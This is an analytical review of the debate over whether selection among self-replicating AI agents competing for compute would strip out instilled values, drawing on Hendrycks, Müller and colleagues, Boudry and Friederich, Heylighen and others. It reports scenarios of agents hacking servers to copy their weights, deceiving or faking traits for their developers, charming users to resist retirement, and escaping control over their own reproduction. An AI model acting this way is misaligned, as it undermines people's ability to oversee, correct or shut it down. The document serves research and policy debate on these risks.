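# Selection pressures on replicating AI agents under constrained compute

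## Replicating agents, lineages and limited compute

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps towards a goal. Anyone who has an agent's files can copy them, alter the copy and run both versions. In tests, some agents have copied themselves. Every running copy needs compute (processing power, memory and running time). Compute is costly and finite, so agents that spread will eventually compete for it, and the kinds that make the most copies with a given amount of compute may come to outnumber the rest.

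Biologists call this kind of competition natural selection. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite two forerunners of the idea that it might apply to machines. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly, and Farmer and Belin argued in 1991 that self-reproducing artificial life could evolve beyond human control. The question is more pressing now because developers train goals and limits on conduct into their models. If keeping to those values takes an agent some compute, agents without them might replicate faster. Researchers disagree about whether that will happen and what could prevent it.

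### What passes from an agent to its copy

The core of a present-day agent is a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The agent also has written instructions (the system prompt), tools, code that lets the model issue commands (often called a harness), and any notes it has stored from earlier work. Someone who copies an agent has to decide how much of this to take. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, lists the options as the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. A copy made from the weights alone lacks everything the original learned while working.

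Safety researchers usually count an agent as self-replicating only if it copies more than its weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reserves the term for an agent that sets up a complete working replica of itself, including its weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. Agents built on closed models cannot do this, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. In the experiments in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), such agents copied only the agent system and its configuration, and the copies kept calling the same model over the network. All the copies therefore depend on one set of weights that the developer can change or withdraw.

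An instance is one running copy of an agent. Because models differ so much in size, a simple count of running copies would mean little, so Lo and Zhao define one instance as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Under this definition, a larger model counts as several instances, and population size measures compute rather than the number of models in use.

A lineage is a series of instances, each of which descends from an earlier one by copying or design and inherits traits from it. Theorists define lineages differently. For Lo and Zhao, instances belong to the same lineage when they share a heritable policy, as members of a model family do. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, counts every descendant of a program as part of its lineage, however little it resembles the program. The difference matters once AIs design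 their own successors, because a program's lineage in Harris's sense could then flourish even if none of the program's own traits survived.

Fitness is the expected number of copies, or amount of compute, that an instance passes to the next cycle. What is best for one instance can be bad for its lineage. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which all copies of an agent face the same choice between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations only the copies that finish the task reproduce, and in the other 20% only those that observe the rule do. A copy that always chooses the task has an 80% chance of reproducing, the highest any single copy can achieve. But a lineage made up of such copies dies out the first time reproduction depends on observing the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run splits its copies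 80 to 20 between the task and the rule, even though each copy then has only a 68% chance of reproducing. This result depends on every copy facing the same conditions at once, which is roughly true of instances that share weights and data centres.

### The conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, so parents who contribute many descendants tend to have offspring who do the same. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so a population would evolve whether the correlation between parent and offspring came from genes or culture. On his account,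 anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. This generality lets writers such as Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extend the theory to software.

An agent that copies its weights file and starts a new instance has replicated, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that this is not Darwinian evolution, because the copy is perfect and selection has no variation to act on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list the likely sources of variation: agents or people rewrite instructions, fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller body of data), merge several models, create tools, or let an agent modify itself.

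A change is inherited only if it persists in the material that the next copy receives. Rana and Singh list prompts, memories, tools, code, policies and adapters (small sets of added weights) as such material. An agent that improves its own notes passes on the improvement only if the notes are copied too. Lewontin's wording also requires parent and offspring to share fitness, which is more demanding than resemblance. If an agent thrives because its owner has a large budget, even an exact copy on someone else's account does not inherit that advantage.

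Differences in reproduction are the easiest of the three to find. A company creates them when it retires a weak model and runs more instances of a strong one. Rana and Singh list benchmarks, user engagement, market performance and the evasion of controls among the possible pressures. These differences don't require any agent to want to reproduce, only that agents with a certain trait end up with more copies, or more compute, because of it.

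### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price put the logic into one line, which Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains as follows. Give each parent a score z for some trait, such as the fraction of its compute that an agent spends on helping people. Let w be the parent's relative fitness, its lineage's share of the population after one cycle divided by its share before. Let Δz be the difference between the offspring's score and the parent's. The change in the population's average score is then

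change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

where Cov is the covariance across parents and E the average over them.

The first term measures selection. It is positive when parents with high scores leave more offspring, and negative when they leave fewer. Price showed that it equals the slope of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait. The term is zero if all agents are alike, or if the trait has no bearing on how many copies they leave.

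The second term measures transmission, the systematic differences between parents and their offspring, with fitter parents counting for more. It includes the effects of copying errors, a developer's decision to retrain the next generation, and the choices of an AI that designs its successor. Mutations in organisms are mostly small and random, but Harris notes that an AI-designed descendant may have little in common with its parent after a single generation. The transmission term can therefore be far larger for AI than it usually is in biology, and it can consistently shift traits in one direction.

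Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and yields no predictions by itself. It follows from the definitions of its terms, so a forecast also requires a model of how the agents live and copy. The equation does help to locate a disagreement. People who think competition will strip out the values that developers instilled expect the first term to be negative and the second not to make up for it, while those who trust retraining are relying on the second term.

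### Breeder and ecosystem settings

How strong selection is, and what it rewards, depends on who decides which agents get copied. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish two cases. In a breeder setting, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises in an open environment, human control erodes, and variants spread through their own success at getting compute. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger is overstated but accepts the distinction, and he treats control over reproduction as what determines whether selection becomes dangerous.

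The source of an agent's compute roughly indicates the setting. In Harris's model, a program's fitness is the amount of compute that people allot to its descendants, based on either a task score or their own judgment. In Lo and Zhao's model, instances earn resources, such as revenue and attention, that can support further instances. Agents can also steal compute. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested agents that were instructed to break into a server and deploy a copy of their weights and harness there.

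Allotted compute belongs to the breeder setting and stolen compute to the ecosystem setting. Earned compute could belong to either. If a company collects the revenue and decides which of its models to expand, the company is still the breeder. An agent that rents servers with its own earnings belongs to the ecosystem setting, because its customers pay for a service and nobody has chosen it as the parent of the next generation.

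A population could also move from one setting to the other. Müller and colleagues describe one route in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). In this route, an agent that deceives people gains leverage over them, which lets it do more. If that makes it able to replicate with heritable variation, uncontrolled evolution can begin.

### What a fixed supply of compute adds

Selection can occur without scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than either can use. If one divides faster, its share of the total rises, though neither strain takes anything from the other. Likewise, if agents had unlimited compute, a slower lineage would become a smaller share of the population even as its own numbers kept growing.

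Competition is harsher when the supply of compute is fixed. If the available machines can run 10,000 instances and all of them are busy, each instance that one lineage adds displaces an instance of another lineage. A lineage that would otherwise only grow more slowly than its rivals now shrinks. People also use this compute and the electricity that powers it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of work by Müller and his co-authors, warns that an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival.

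A hypothetical example shows how fast a small handicap can add up. Lineage A spends 10% of its compute on a service to people that returns nothing to it, and the rest on making and running copies. Lineage B is identical but provides no service. The ratio of A's instances to B's falls by 10% each cycle. A starts with 99% of a pool of 10,000 instances.

| Cycle | A's share | Instances of A | Instances of B |
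|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 9,900 | 100 |
| 10 | 97% | 9,718 | 282 |
| 20 | 92% | 9,233 | 767 |
| 30 | 81% | 8,076 | 1,924 |
| 44 | 49% | 4,898 | 5,102 |
| 60 | 15% | 1,510 | 8,490 |
| 87 | 1% | 102 | 9,898 |

A falls to half the population after about 44 cycles and to 1% after about 87. The early decline is easy to miss. A loses only 11 of its 9,900 instances in the first cycle, because there are so few instances of B to displace them, and it still has more than 90% of the pool after 20 cycles. The Price equation explains this slow start, since its selection term is proportional to the variance of the trait, and a population in which 99% are alike has very little variance. When the two lineages are equal in size, A loses about 260 instances in one cycle.

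How long this takes in years depends on what counts as a cycle. Lo and Zhao take one cycle of training and deployment to last between three months and a year, which would put the halfway point 11 to 44 years away. Agents that copied themselves without waiting for a new round of training could reach it much sooner. Lo and Zhao give a similar calculation for a service that uses 5% of an instance's resources, where people reward helpful and unhelpful agents alike and failures are rare. Over 50 AI generations, which they set equal to one human generation, the ratio of helpful to unhelpful agents falls to about 0.077 of its starting value.

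If users pay for the service, and the payment buys A compute worth 12% of what it started with, A's factor becomes 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 and A gains on B in every cycle. The advantage is slight, so A would need about 232 cycles to grow from 1% of the pool to half. Which lineage prevails depends on whether the payment buys more compute than the service uses, and how quickly depends on the size of the difference.

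The example assumes faithful inheritance, no retraining and a single shared pool, and much of the dispute over AI evolution concerns whether these assumptions hold. If inheritance is unreliable, some copies of A will drop the service and some copies of B will take it up, and the outcome depends on which happens more often. Retraining can offset selection altogether. If developers convert one in twenty of B's new copies to A's behaviour in every cycle, the population settles at half A and half B. If they convert one in ten, B's share falls towards zero. B harms A only by competing for the shared pool, so a developer who reserves machines for A alone keeps A's numbers fixed however efficiently B replicates elsewhere.

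## The case that selection will favour replication over instilled values

Farmer and Belin's 1991 warning concerned artificial life. More recent versions of the argument start with the firms and armies that build AI, and are meant to explain why people would contribute to such an evolution even if most of them disliked the result.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, is the fullest statement of this case. The argument is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens the measures people would otherwise use to shape AIs. If both premises are true, the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish.

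The argument can hold even if most developers build agents that reliably serve people. Others will build less reliable agents, and if those spread faster, the reliable ones become a shrinking share of the total. Hendrycks needs only a population of different agents and a reason for the less scrupulous ones to multiply, whereas many other arguments about AI risk start from a flaw in training that gives a model a goal its makers never intended.

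### How competition weakens safety measures

Hendrycks imagines companies that adapt AI agents to their own tasks and limit their conduct. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it has more options than the first, so on average it gets better results. Companies then copy what works. As long as people choose agents by their results, law-breaking agents will become more common even if nobody wants them.

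Human supervision could disappear in a similar way. Staff check an agent's work at first. After a year without corrections, the checks look like a waste of money, and competitors who have dropped them can charge less. The company gives the agent vaguer goals, then a bank account, then authority over other AIs. Governments may face a starker choice. Hendrycks describes wartime leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they deploy them, and certain defeat if they don't and the enemy does. They might rationally take the risk, and so might the enemy, although both would be safer if neither did.

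Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already has this effect. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, which made it more versatile and much harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned and in some cases discovered only after release.

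This history shows that developers will give up transparency to gain performance, but it is weaker evidence that AIs become less willing to serve people as they improve. A language model can follow a far wider range of instructions than Deep Blue could, and can refuse harmful ones. Hendrycks accepts that developers have some commercial reasons to make models safer, but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them.

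Hendrycks thinks there is little use here in distinguishing natural selection from breeding, in which people decide which agents to copy. People under competitive pressure mostly choose what keeps them competitive, which may differ from what they would choose if they were free to put safety first. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. A population of agents could therefore lose its instilled values even if a person approved every copy.

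### Selfishness without a motive

Hendrycks uses "selfish" much as evolutionary biologists do, for behaviour that spreads an organism's own information, often at the expense of others. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that lives in the livers of grazing animals. Before reaching them, it infects an ant and makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke does not understand what it is doing. The behaviour spread because flukes that had this effect on ants left more descendants than other flukes.

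An AI can be selfish in the same sense. An AI that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a human being. So does one that charms its users until they protest against its retirement, or one so entangled in a company's operations that nobody dares to switch it off. Each of these traits makes further copies more likely, whether or not the AI has any goal related to copying.

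The definition of selfishness concerns the spread of information, such as genes, rather than the individual's own benefit. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder protects relatives that carry the same genes. By the same reasoning, Hendrycks calls AIs selfish if they are generous to one another and indifferent to people. A selfish AI also need not hoard power or preserve itself, since it may spread faster by giving its resources to its copies.

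Such a broad definition makes the premise easier to defend, but it also means that selfishness is not always dangerous. People might copy a medical model thousands of times because it helps patients, which would also spread the model's information. To reach a conclusion about danger, Hendrycks has to show that harmful ways of spreading will often beat helpful ones. Part of his answer is that people adopt AIs that merely appear useful as well as those that are. People find it hard to tell the two apart when the AIs know more than they do, so an AI that only appears useful may earn the same reward for less work.

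He takes the argument furthest with what he calls fitness convergence. If AIs can edit their own values, some may come to value their own propagation directly. An AI that uses resources for anything else then falls behind, until propagation is the main goal of every AI that remains competitive. Fitness convergence extends the example of lineages A and B to every value that does not help an AI propagate. It is the most speculative part of the case, because it assumes that agents can rewrite their values and that competition is too severe for any lineage to use resources for anything but propagation.

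### Why altruism might not extend to people

Evolution has also produced a good deal of altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's offspring. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* examines whether each mechanism that biologists use to explain such behaviour would lead AIs to help people.

Kin selection explains help between relatives. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a tendency to help others spreads when

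rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, roughly how likely they are to share the same heritable trait. For two exact copies of an agent, r is 1, so it pays one copy to help the other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. People carry none of an agent's weights. For them r is close to zero, so a tendency to help them would spread only if the benefit were enormous compared with the cost. Hendrycks concludes that kin selection would make AIs favour one another over people.

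Group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups, would likewise favour cooperation with people only while they contribute something, because a group of people and AIs would have to outperform a group of AIs alone. It can also worsen relations between groups. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but attack members of other troops.

Hendrycks argues that moral reasoning would keep sufficiently intelligent AIs from harming people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths favour people, and the AIs act on them. An AI that concluded it ought to maximise total happiness might decide to replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

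Reciprocity is the biggest problem for Hendrycks's argument. Animals and people often help those who can repay them, or help in order to gain a good reputation. He thinks AIs would have reason to do this with people only as long as people can benefit them, just as we rarely cooperate with ravens because they have little to offer us. But AIs need electricity, chips and data centres, all of which people currently control. An agent doesn't need kinship with people to serve them in exchange for compute. So the argument depends on people losing control of these resources, or on AIs learning to get them without giving anything in return.

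### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the case from biology. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry helped develop the theory of major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single-celled to multicellular organisms. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Such systems would have to meet all of Lewontin's conditions.

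Müller and his co-authors find some of the requirements met in existing research. Some developers already use evolutionary search, in which software generates many variants of a prompt or model and keeps the best. Others work on learning rules that improve themselves, on agents that grade their own output or deploy themselves, and on AI that writes code for robots and other software. Each project meets only some of the requirements, but Müller and his co-authors think these trends may soon combine into systems that meet them all. If so, they think it could be another major transition, a "Life 2.0" in which evolution acts on software as well as on living things.

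Müller and colleagues worry most about the ecosystem setting, where they argue that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, as it has even among very simple digital organisms. They also worry about the breeder setting. Farmers have selected animals for traits that leave the farmer in control of breeding, and over thousands of years livestock have become easier to manage. AI developers instead select for cognitive ability, usually as benchmarks measure it. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises the argument, more intelligent systems are also more able to deceive people and escape their control, so the breeders would gradually weaken their own position. In a later reply to critics, Müller and colleagues add that people can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

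The danger could arise before AI is as intelligent as people. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it manipulates mammals to its own advantage, because variants that happened to change their hosts' behaviour in ways that helped the virus spread became more common. A population of fairly simple agents could in principle come to exploit human weaknesses in the same way, without any agent working out how. The authors therefore suspect that human-level AI may be a less critical milestone than AI complex enough to evolve further complexity. Boudry quotes this passage in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and agrees that the debate concentrates too much on human-level intelligence, but he disagrees with them about how close the danger is.

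The rabies example shows that a parasite can be far simpler than its host. It is weaker evidence about how quickly one could appear, since blind variation usually needs many generations and many hosts. Müller and his co-authors expect AI to evolve faster because agents can pass on what they have learned and improve themselves by design. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes one such shortcut, in which a language model could predict which functions it needs in order to replicate and survive, then find code that provides them, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. But this shortcut requires a capable model, and the rabies example was meant to show that such capabilities are unnecessary. Without them, evolution may be slow.

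The paper mainly recommends keeping AI reproduction under central human control, which must be "absolute and complete", on the grounds that anything less would favour the systems that evade it. It also recommends that regulators restrict replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. Absolute control would be hard to achieve because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Rana and Singh support controls on evolvable AI, but point out that regulators would first need a measurable threshold for deciding which systems to control.

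It is uncertain how soon all this might happen, and Müller and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want governments to act before the evidence is conclusive, because some experts consider the collapse of human society possible. This is a reason to guard against evolvable AI even if the chance of disaster is quite small, but it is not evidence of how large that chance is.

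### Selection for virality

Heylighen (2026) rejects most arguments that AI threatens human survival, but *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives the case some support. Heylighen argues that present language models have no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources. Organisms have such drives because they must constantly maintain themselves, and natural selection removed those that did it badly. An animal spits out a bitter berry because its ancestors' distaste for bitterness kept them from eating poison. Language models have no such ancestry. People have selected them for usefulness, which tends to make them submissive, and sometimes so eager to please that they encourage users' delusions.

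Heylighen also rejects the common argument that a highly intelligent AI would seek power and remove obstacles whatever its final goal. He thinks an agent that tried to anticipate every possible obstacle would face more possibilities than any computer could examine. In his view, language models avoid this problem by proposing steps that seem plausible based on human writing, and they acquire human values along with that sense of what is plausible.

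Yet Heylighen's reassurance depends on what AI is selected for, and he accepts that this could change. If agents could copy themselves and the copies could vary, selection for "virality", the number of copies an agent produces, might displace selection for usefulness. He thinks the agent could then become a spreading parasite, like a computer virus but able to adapt. Agents that needed electricity to make more copies might compete with people for it. He concludes that giving AI agents the power to replicate is probably unwise.

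Heylighen and Hendrycks disagree about agents that people choose. Heylighen thinks selection by users keeps present models benign. Hendrycks thinks it can also erode a model's values, since users under pressure will pick whatever gets results. Both see danger in agents that spread without anyone choosing them.

### Cowen's objection and the formal models

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Hendrycks in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). According to Cowen, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen did not see how a purely verbal argument could justify that figure, when evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models that could have been used to test the argument.

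He wanted any such model to include two features of human behaviour. People copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as users did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs would evolve to please people, at least for some time. People can also use principal-agent contracts, which reward an agent for its results when nobody can watch all of its work. Such a contract might get the best possible work out of an AI that is indifferent to risk. An AI that dislikes risk would do less than the ideal amount, though often still a fair amount. If an AI did no useful work, people might stop investing in it, which would select against that kind of AI.

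Hendrycks has a partial answer to Cowen, because an AI can please people without serving them. But Cowen's point is about whether good service or deception does more to increase the number of copies of an AI. Both may increase it, and a verbal argument cannot establish which has the larger effect.

Researchers have since built formal models, and their conclusions are mixed. In Harris's model, programs design their own successors, and fitness need not increase. Each program might design a less fit successor, so that fitness falls towards zero. Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest level within reach, but the proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that starts a line of descendants just like itself. The kind of AI that then prevails depends on what people reward. If deceiving human judges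 adds to an AI's fitness, selection favours deception along with real ability, and Harris suggests that objective tests could reduce this risk.

Lo and Zhao calculate that helpful agents lose ground to unhelpful ones, which seems to support Hendrycks. But they assume that people reward both kinds of agent equally, and Cowen doubts this.

### What the case assumes

Hendrycks argues that natural selection is bound to occur once the basic conditions are in place, and that only its strength is uncertain. He expects it to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different kinds, and if firms or countries compete intensely. He suggests that AIs could go through millions or even billions of generations within a human lifetime, but this assumes they modify and copy themselves without waiting for people. With cycles of three months to a year, the range Lo and Zhao use, 80 years would contain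 only 80 to 320 generations.

The case also depends on instilled values being a disadvantage. Strong selection removes them only if agents that hold them end up with fewer copies or less compute than agents that do not. Hendrycks infers this disadvantage from the extra options open to an agent with fewer scruples. But a bank may pay more for an agent that never breaks the law. If the extra income buys more compute than the lost options would have, stronger competition will spread the scruples faster.

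Inheritance has to be reliable enough for small advantages to accumulate. When an agent drops a value that slows its replication, its copies must inherit that change, and developers must not restore the value in new copies as fast as selection removes it.

Finally, the people who object to the outcome must be unable to stop it. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could thwart natural selection, so his case requires firms and governments to fail to agree on limits. For Müller and his co-authors, and for Heylighen, the critical step is agents gaining the ability to replicate outside human control. Even then, agents that depended on people for electricity, hardware or income would have a reason to remain useful to them, so the case is strongest for agents that can obtain all three without human consent.

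## The case that human choice will keep AI evolution domesticated

OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 and chose how to train it and when to release it. GPT-5 did not emerge from competition among copies of GPT-4. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich say they think decisions like these undermine Hendrycks's argument. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions and so counts as natural selection in a minimal sense, but they deny that this makes selfish AI likely.

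Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes definitions partway through. He needs only Lewontin's conditions to establish that AIs undergo natural selection, and those conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. But his conclusion that selection tends to produce selfishness relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody selects on purpose. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between deliberate and undirected selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology but think the difference matters greatly for predicting what AIs will be like, because a breeder can make docility the fittest trait.

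### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

They describe how AI development differs from evolution in the wild using an idea from Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features that affect how selection works. In a paradigm case, copying is very accurate but not perfect, and there is plenty of variation. Small changes to an organism usually make small changes to its fitness, and success depends on the organism's own traits more than on luck.

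Many populations fall short of this. Slime moulds have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest of the body. Empires grow at different rates but don't have offspring in any clear sense, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating. The usual lessons of natural selection may not apply to these marginal cases.

Boudry and Friederich expect AI to be a marginal case of Darwinian evolution in several respects. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Developers also borrow from rivals' work, so a useful technique can spread between unrelated models within a single generation. If every firm adopts an improvement, it no longer gives one lineage an advantage over the others. But evolution with borrowing can still be harmful. Bacteria also exchange genes between lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread.

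Foresight is the dimension that matters most to Boudry and Friederich's argument. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and people then decide which of the resulting models to keep. Boudry and Friederich think this selection matters more, because an intelligent selector would determine which variants spread even if variation were random. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treated evolution as less Darwinian the more it involves directed search, top-down design and comprehension.

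A low score on these scales removes a reason to expect selfishness by default, but it does not make docility likely. Docility depends on what the selector wants, and the selector might not be human. Boudry and Friederich argue that an advanced AI designing its own successors would also use foresight, so its evolution would not be blind. That may be true, but people would no longer be doing the selecting, and the AI's choices would serve people only if its aims did.

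### Dogs, cats and control over reproduction

Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which animals breed, and it has gone feral once the animals escape and regain control of their own breeding. By this test, house cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

Dogs are the main example of what human selection can achieve. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. People often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least prevent it from breeding. Some dogs leave far more descendants than others, as animals do in the wild, but under human selection the gentle ones have the advantage.

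Breeders like spaniels' floppy ears, so they breed more spaniels. Boudry and Friederich think that calling the spaniel's genes selfish for this reason is technically correct but misleading. The breeders' taste already explains the ears, and the genes' success doesn't suggest that the dog will be selfish. Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness has the same problem.

Domesticated animals are not always safe. People have bred some dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI for lethality while keeping full control over which versions it copied. The domestication analogy therefore supports only the conclusion that AIs will tend to have the traits their breeders reward.

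Biologists also disagree about whether human control is the right test of domestication. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) points out that between 76% and 83% of dogs live outside direct human control. It defines a domestic population as one that cannot sustain itself outside an environment shaped by people, regardless of who chooses its mates. Under this definition, domestication can begin without anyone intending it. Rice farming attracted the red junglefowl from which chickens descend, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet.

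If Lord and colleagues are right, the tameness of dogs is weaker evidence for the power of deliberate breeding than Boudry and Friederich suggest. An AI agent that copied itself without permission, but could run only in commercial data centres, would also be feral by Boudry and Friederich's test but domestic by Lord and colleagues' definition. A history of breeding doesn't guarantee that people can regain control later, either. Free-living pigs do an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States alone, and large populations of dogs, cats and goats thrive despite intensive efforts to cull or sterilise them.

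Unlike a dog, an AI might work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the objection may be circular. For evolution to produce such an AI, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

The charge of circularity is hasty, because selection needs only a few agents with a slight tendency to deceive, and that tendency could come from another source, such as the human writing on which models train. The point about generations is stronger. Boudry and Friederich accept that a deceptive AI could do great harm without any gradual build-up, but in that case natural selection would not be the explanation.

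### What training selects for

In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) reaches similar conclusions by looking at how developers build models. He describes selection in machine learning as acting on parameters (a model's weights), architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that must survive. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors on a task, and this objective does not include the model's own survival. Even a poor intermediate version yields information that improves the next one, whereas an animal that dies without offspring contributes nothing to later generations.

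Organisms have to maintain themselves and reproduce, or their lineage ends. An AI model can remain unused until someone needs it, and people can copy or update it. Many products also combine several models, sometimes dozens, each running briefly for one part of a task. Drexler sees no persistent entity in such a system that would benefit from a drive to survive. He accepts that models can learn survival-oriented behaviour from human writing or some kinds of training, but he thinks developers can change such habits more easily than drives on which everything else depends.

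This is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct from training alone. It is less reassuring about what happens after training, when a company chooses which finished models to keep running. Whole systems do then persist or disappear, and a model may persist because its users have grown attached to it. Drexler compares this wider process to animal breeding and worries about where it leads. Social media algorithms selected for engagement have caused addiction and polarisation without any drive to survive, and AI selected to please people could similarly weaken their judgement.

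Drexler also argues that anyone who thinks all highly capable AI will be dangerous must rule out every safe design, while he only needs to show that some exist. That is a fair reply to a claim about intelligence in general, but it does not answer Hendrycks, who accepts that some developers will build reliable agents and asks which agents will spread.

### Who buys AI, and what they can see

Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless competition between AI companies favors whatever traits customers and regulators reward, which could mean docility. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems that serve people even slightly better to multiply from one generation to the next.

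The main evidence for this view comes from older technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

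These industries became safer in different ways. Airline passengers are both the buyers and the likely victims, and they hear about crashes. Households that buy electricity usually can't tell which reactor it came from, so regulation must explain more of the improvement in nuclear safety than customer choice does. Boudry and Friederich say the result depends on strict regulation, liability laws and customers who want safety. Whether AI meets these conditions depends on who buys it and what they can observe.

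Someone who pays for a chatbot will notice rude answers and obvious mistakes. A firm that buys a coding agent can measure how fast it works, what it costs and how many bugs turn up later. Neither can easily tell whether the agent would take compute without permission, or whether it behaves well only when someone is watching. Market selection for docility is therefore likely to work best against disobedience that customers notice.

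An agent may also harm people other than its buyer. If an agent gets its owner better prices by deceiving suppliers, the owner has little reason to replace it unless the suppliers find out or the law intervenes. A platform that earns money from advertising may choose the model that keeps users online longest. Boudry compares such products to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. He is right that the harm comes from human aims and not from blind evolution. But cigarettes also show that buyers can sustain a harmful product for a long time, and that a firm's interests can differ from the public's even when people fully control production.

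Boudry and Friederich consider whether AI might be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has so many uses. A reactor fails in well-understood ways, such as a loss of coolant, while AI could cause harm in ways nobody has listed. They reply that a technology with many uses will face many kinds of tests and rules, none of which favours selfishness.

The other reason for doubt is that developers don't fully understand how their models work. Animal breeders didn't understand genetics either, but they could see whether a dog bit, and they still got the traits they wanted. Breeding did sometimes produce harmful results, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. The comparison is weakest for traits that an AI shows only in rare situations or when it is unlikely to get caught.

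The historical cases show that competition does not necessarily make a technology more dangerous, but *The Selfish Machine?* has no data on what AI buyers reward. In a later essay, Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who finds that newer models score better on alignment tests and argues that the pressure to release models has also created incentives to build better alignment tools. The test scores are more direct evidence, but only for the behaviour the tests measure.

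### The exchange in PNAS

In passages that Boudry quotes from their April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the domestication argument depends on an assumption of central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors then all select among the variants. They think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company might select a model for docility, but a platform might then select its descendants for virality, or an attacker might select them for skill at hacking.

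Boudry answered in an essay that Quillette published in May, and then in a shorter letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". In the essay, Boudry argues that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the medieval varieties of crops and dogs, and such varied preferences make it less likely that AIs will all converge on one selfish type. An attacker who selects AI for hacking is also a breeder, though a malicious one.

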